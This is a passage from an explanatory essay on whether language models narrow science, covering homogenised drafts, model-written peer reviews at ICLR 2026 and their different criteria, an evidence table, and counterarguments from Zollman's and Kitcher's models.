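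That timing is suggestive, since a new version may have been trained on more recent human text. But when the team followed the heaviest users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall. The team says it doesn't know why variety dropped when versions changed, and people may also have started using the new version for different tasks. A change in what people type into a chatbot also doesn't show that their beliefs changed. None of this concerned science in particular, and the paper raises an echo chamber among authors and reviewers only as a theoretical possibility.

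### Models that write peer reviews

Reviewers already use language models, so half of that possibility has come about. Abdulhai and colleagues studied the roughly 75,000 reviews submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference. The conference prohibited reviewers from generating reviews with AI, but the detector Pangram classified 21% of the reviews as model-written. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that, according to Pangram, had both a review written entirely by a person and one written entirely by a model. They then used GPT-4o to label the strengths and weaknesses mentioned in each of these 18,000 reviews.

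According to the paper's abstract, the model-written reviews gave scores a full point higher on average, but the averages in its results section are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.30. If a model wrote one of a paper's four reviews, that difference would raise the paper's average by less than 0.08. A small increase shared equally by all papers also wouldn't narrow a field, because the same papers would still rank highest.

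The difference in criteria could matter more. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticize a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. Model-written reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability, which is whether a method still works on larger problems. More attention to reproducibility may well be an improvement. But if a large share of reviews apply the same criteria, authors will learn to write to meet them, and a paper with an important idea that doesn't scale could suffer.

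Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers as an explanation, but not differences between reviewers. A reviewer who breaks the rules to save time may also be more lenient. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can make errors and introduce correlations of its own. They did not sort the papers by whether a model had helped to write them, so the comparison can't show whether model-written reviews favour model-written papers. Models' usual preference for text like their own suggests that they would.

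The table separates what researchers have observed from what they have only modelled.

| Link | Observed | Only modelled or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a language model makes drafts more alike | Yes, in experiments with groups of writers | How much of the rise in matching passages in published papers is due to language models |
| Similar drafts lead a field to frame a problem alike | Only indirectly, in essays and in models' own research ideas | Whether framing spreads among working scientists |
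| Similar framing leads laboratories to choose similar problems | No, although papers that use AI as a research tool cover a narrower range of topics | Whether ghostwriting has any such effect |
| Less variety leads a field to settle on a worse theory | Some related evidence from small experiments | Modelled by Zollman, with results that depend on the setting |
| New models strengthen ideas that older models spread | Mixed evidence from chat logs, none from science | Modelled by Qiu, He and colleagues |
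| Model-written reviews use different criteria | Yes, at one conference | Whether this changes what authors study |

The middle step of this argument, that similar text changes what scientists do, has the weakest evidence. If it doesn't, ghostwriting could make papers repetitive without narrowing the research.

### Reasons to expect less narrowing

Some convergence is progress. Computer scientists moved into deep learning largely because it worked, and funding every alternative equally would have wasted much of the field's effort. Shared standards also make papers more alike, and readers benefit when every paper reports its sample size in the same place. Agreement that comes from evidence should follow new results. If biologists who use a language model agree on inflammation before anyone has a decisive result, while biologists who don't use one remain divided, progress probably doesn't explain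 the agreement.

Scientific writing was formulaic long before ChatGPT. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, an essay on the blog Programmable Mutter, argues that language models are probably worsening old problems rather than creating new ones, by speeding up the tendency of research to follow the conventions of a genre. This fits evidence that computer science papers had been adopting the same sequence of sections since well before 2022. Even so, speeding up this tendency can cause damage that the slower version did not.

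Language models may also make writing easier for people who were kept out by the difficulty of writing in English. A contribution to *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* argues that AI may eventually make every step of research cheaper. More researchers would help in Zollman's model because each brings new data, and large groups nearly always find the right answer however they communicate. A laboratory that can publish for the first time because of a language model adds its measurements to the field even if the language model wrote the discussion section, but it adds less if its hypothesis also came from the language model.

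Another reply, based on Kitcher's argument, is that researchers gain by standing out. If everyone works on inflammation, credit for a discovery about blood supply is easier to win. This incentive should limit how far a field can narrow, especially in the choice of problems, where a discovery can make a career. It does less to prevent similar framing, because researchers get little credit for an unusual paragraph in a discussion section.

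But existing rewards don't always favour variety. The scientists whose research with AI tools covered a narrower range of topics published more, were cited more and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier, according to *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, from the UChicago Data Science Institute. This shows that personal success and a narrower collective focus can go together, but not that narrow research brought the rewards, since more productive scientists may have been more likely to adopt AI.

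To stand out, a laboratory also has to know what its competitors are working on. In Kitcher's argument, a laboratory switches to blood supply because it can see that its competitors are working on inflammation. A biologist who privately gets the inflammation explanation from a chatbot can't see that eleven other laboratories have received it too, and may think it original. The laboratories might find out only when their papers appear, after each has spent a year on the same experiments. To avoid this, a laboratory could ask several models for an explanation before planning its work, assume that competitors have received the most common answer, and test at least one alternative.
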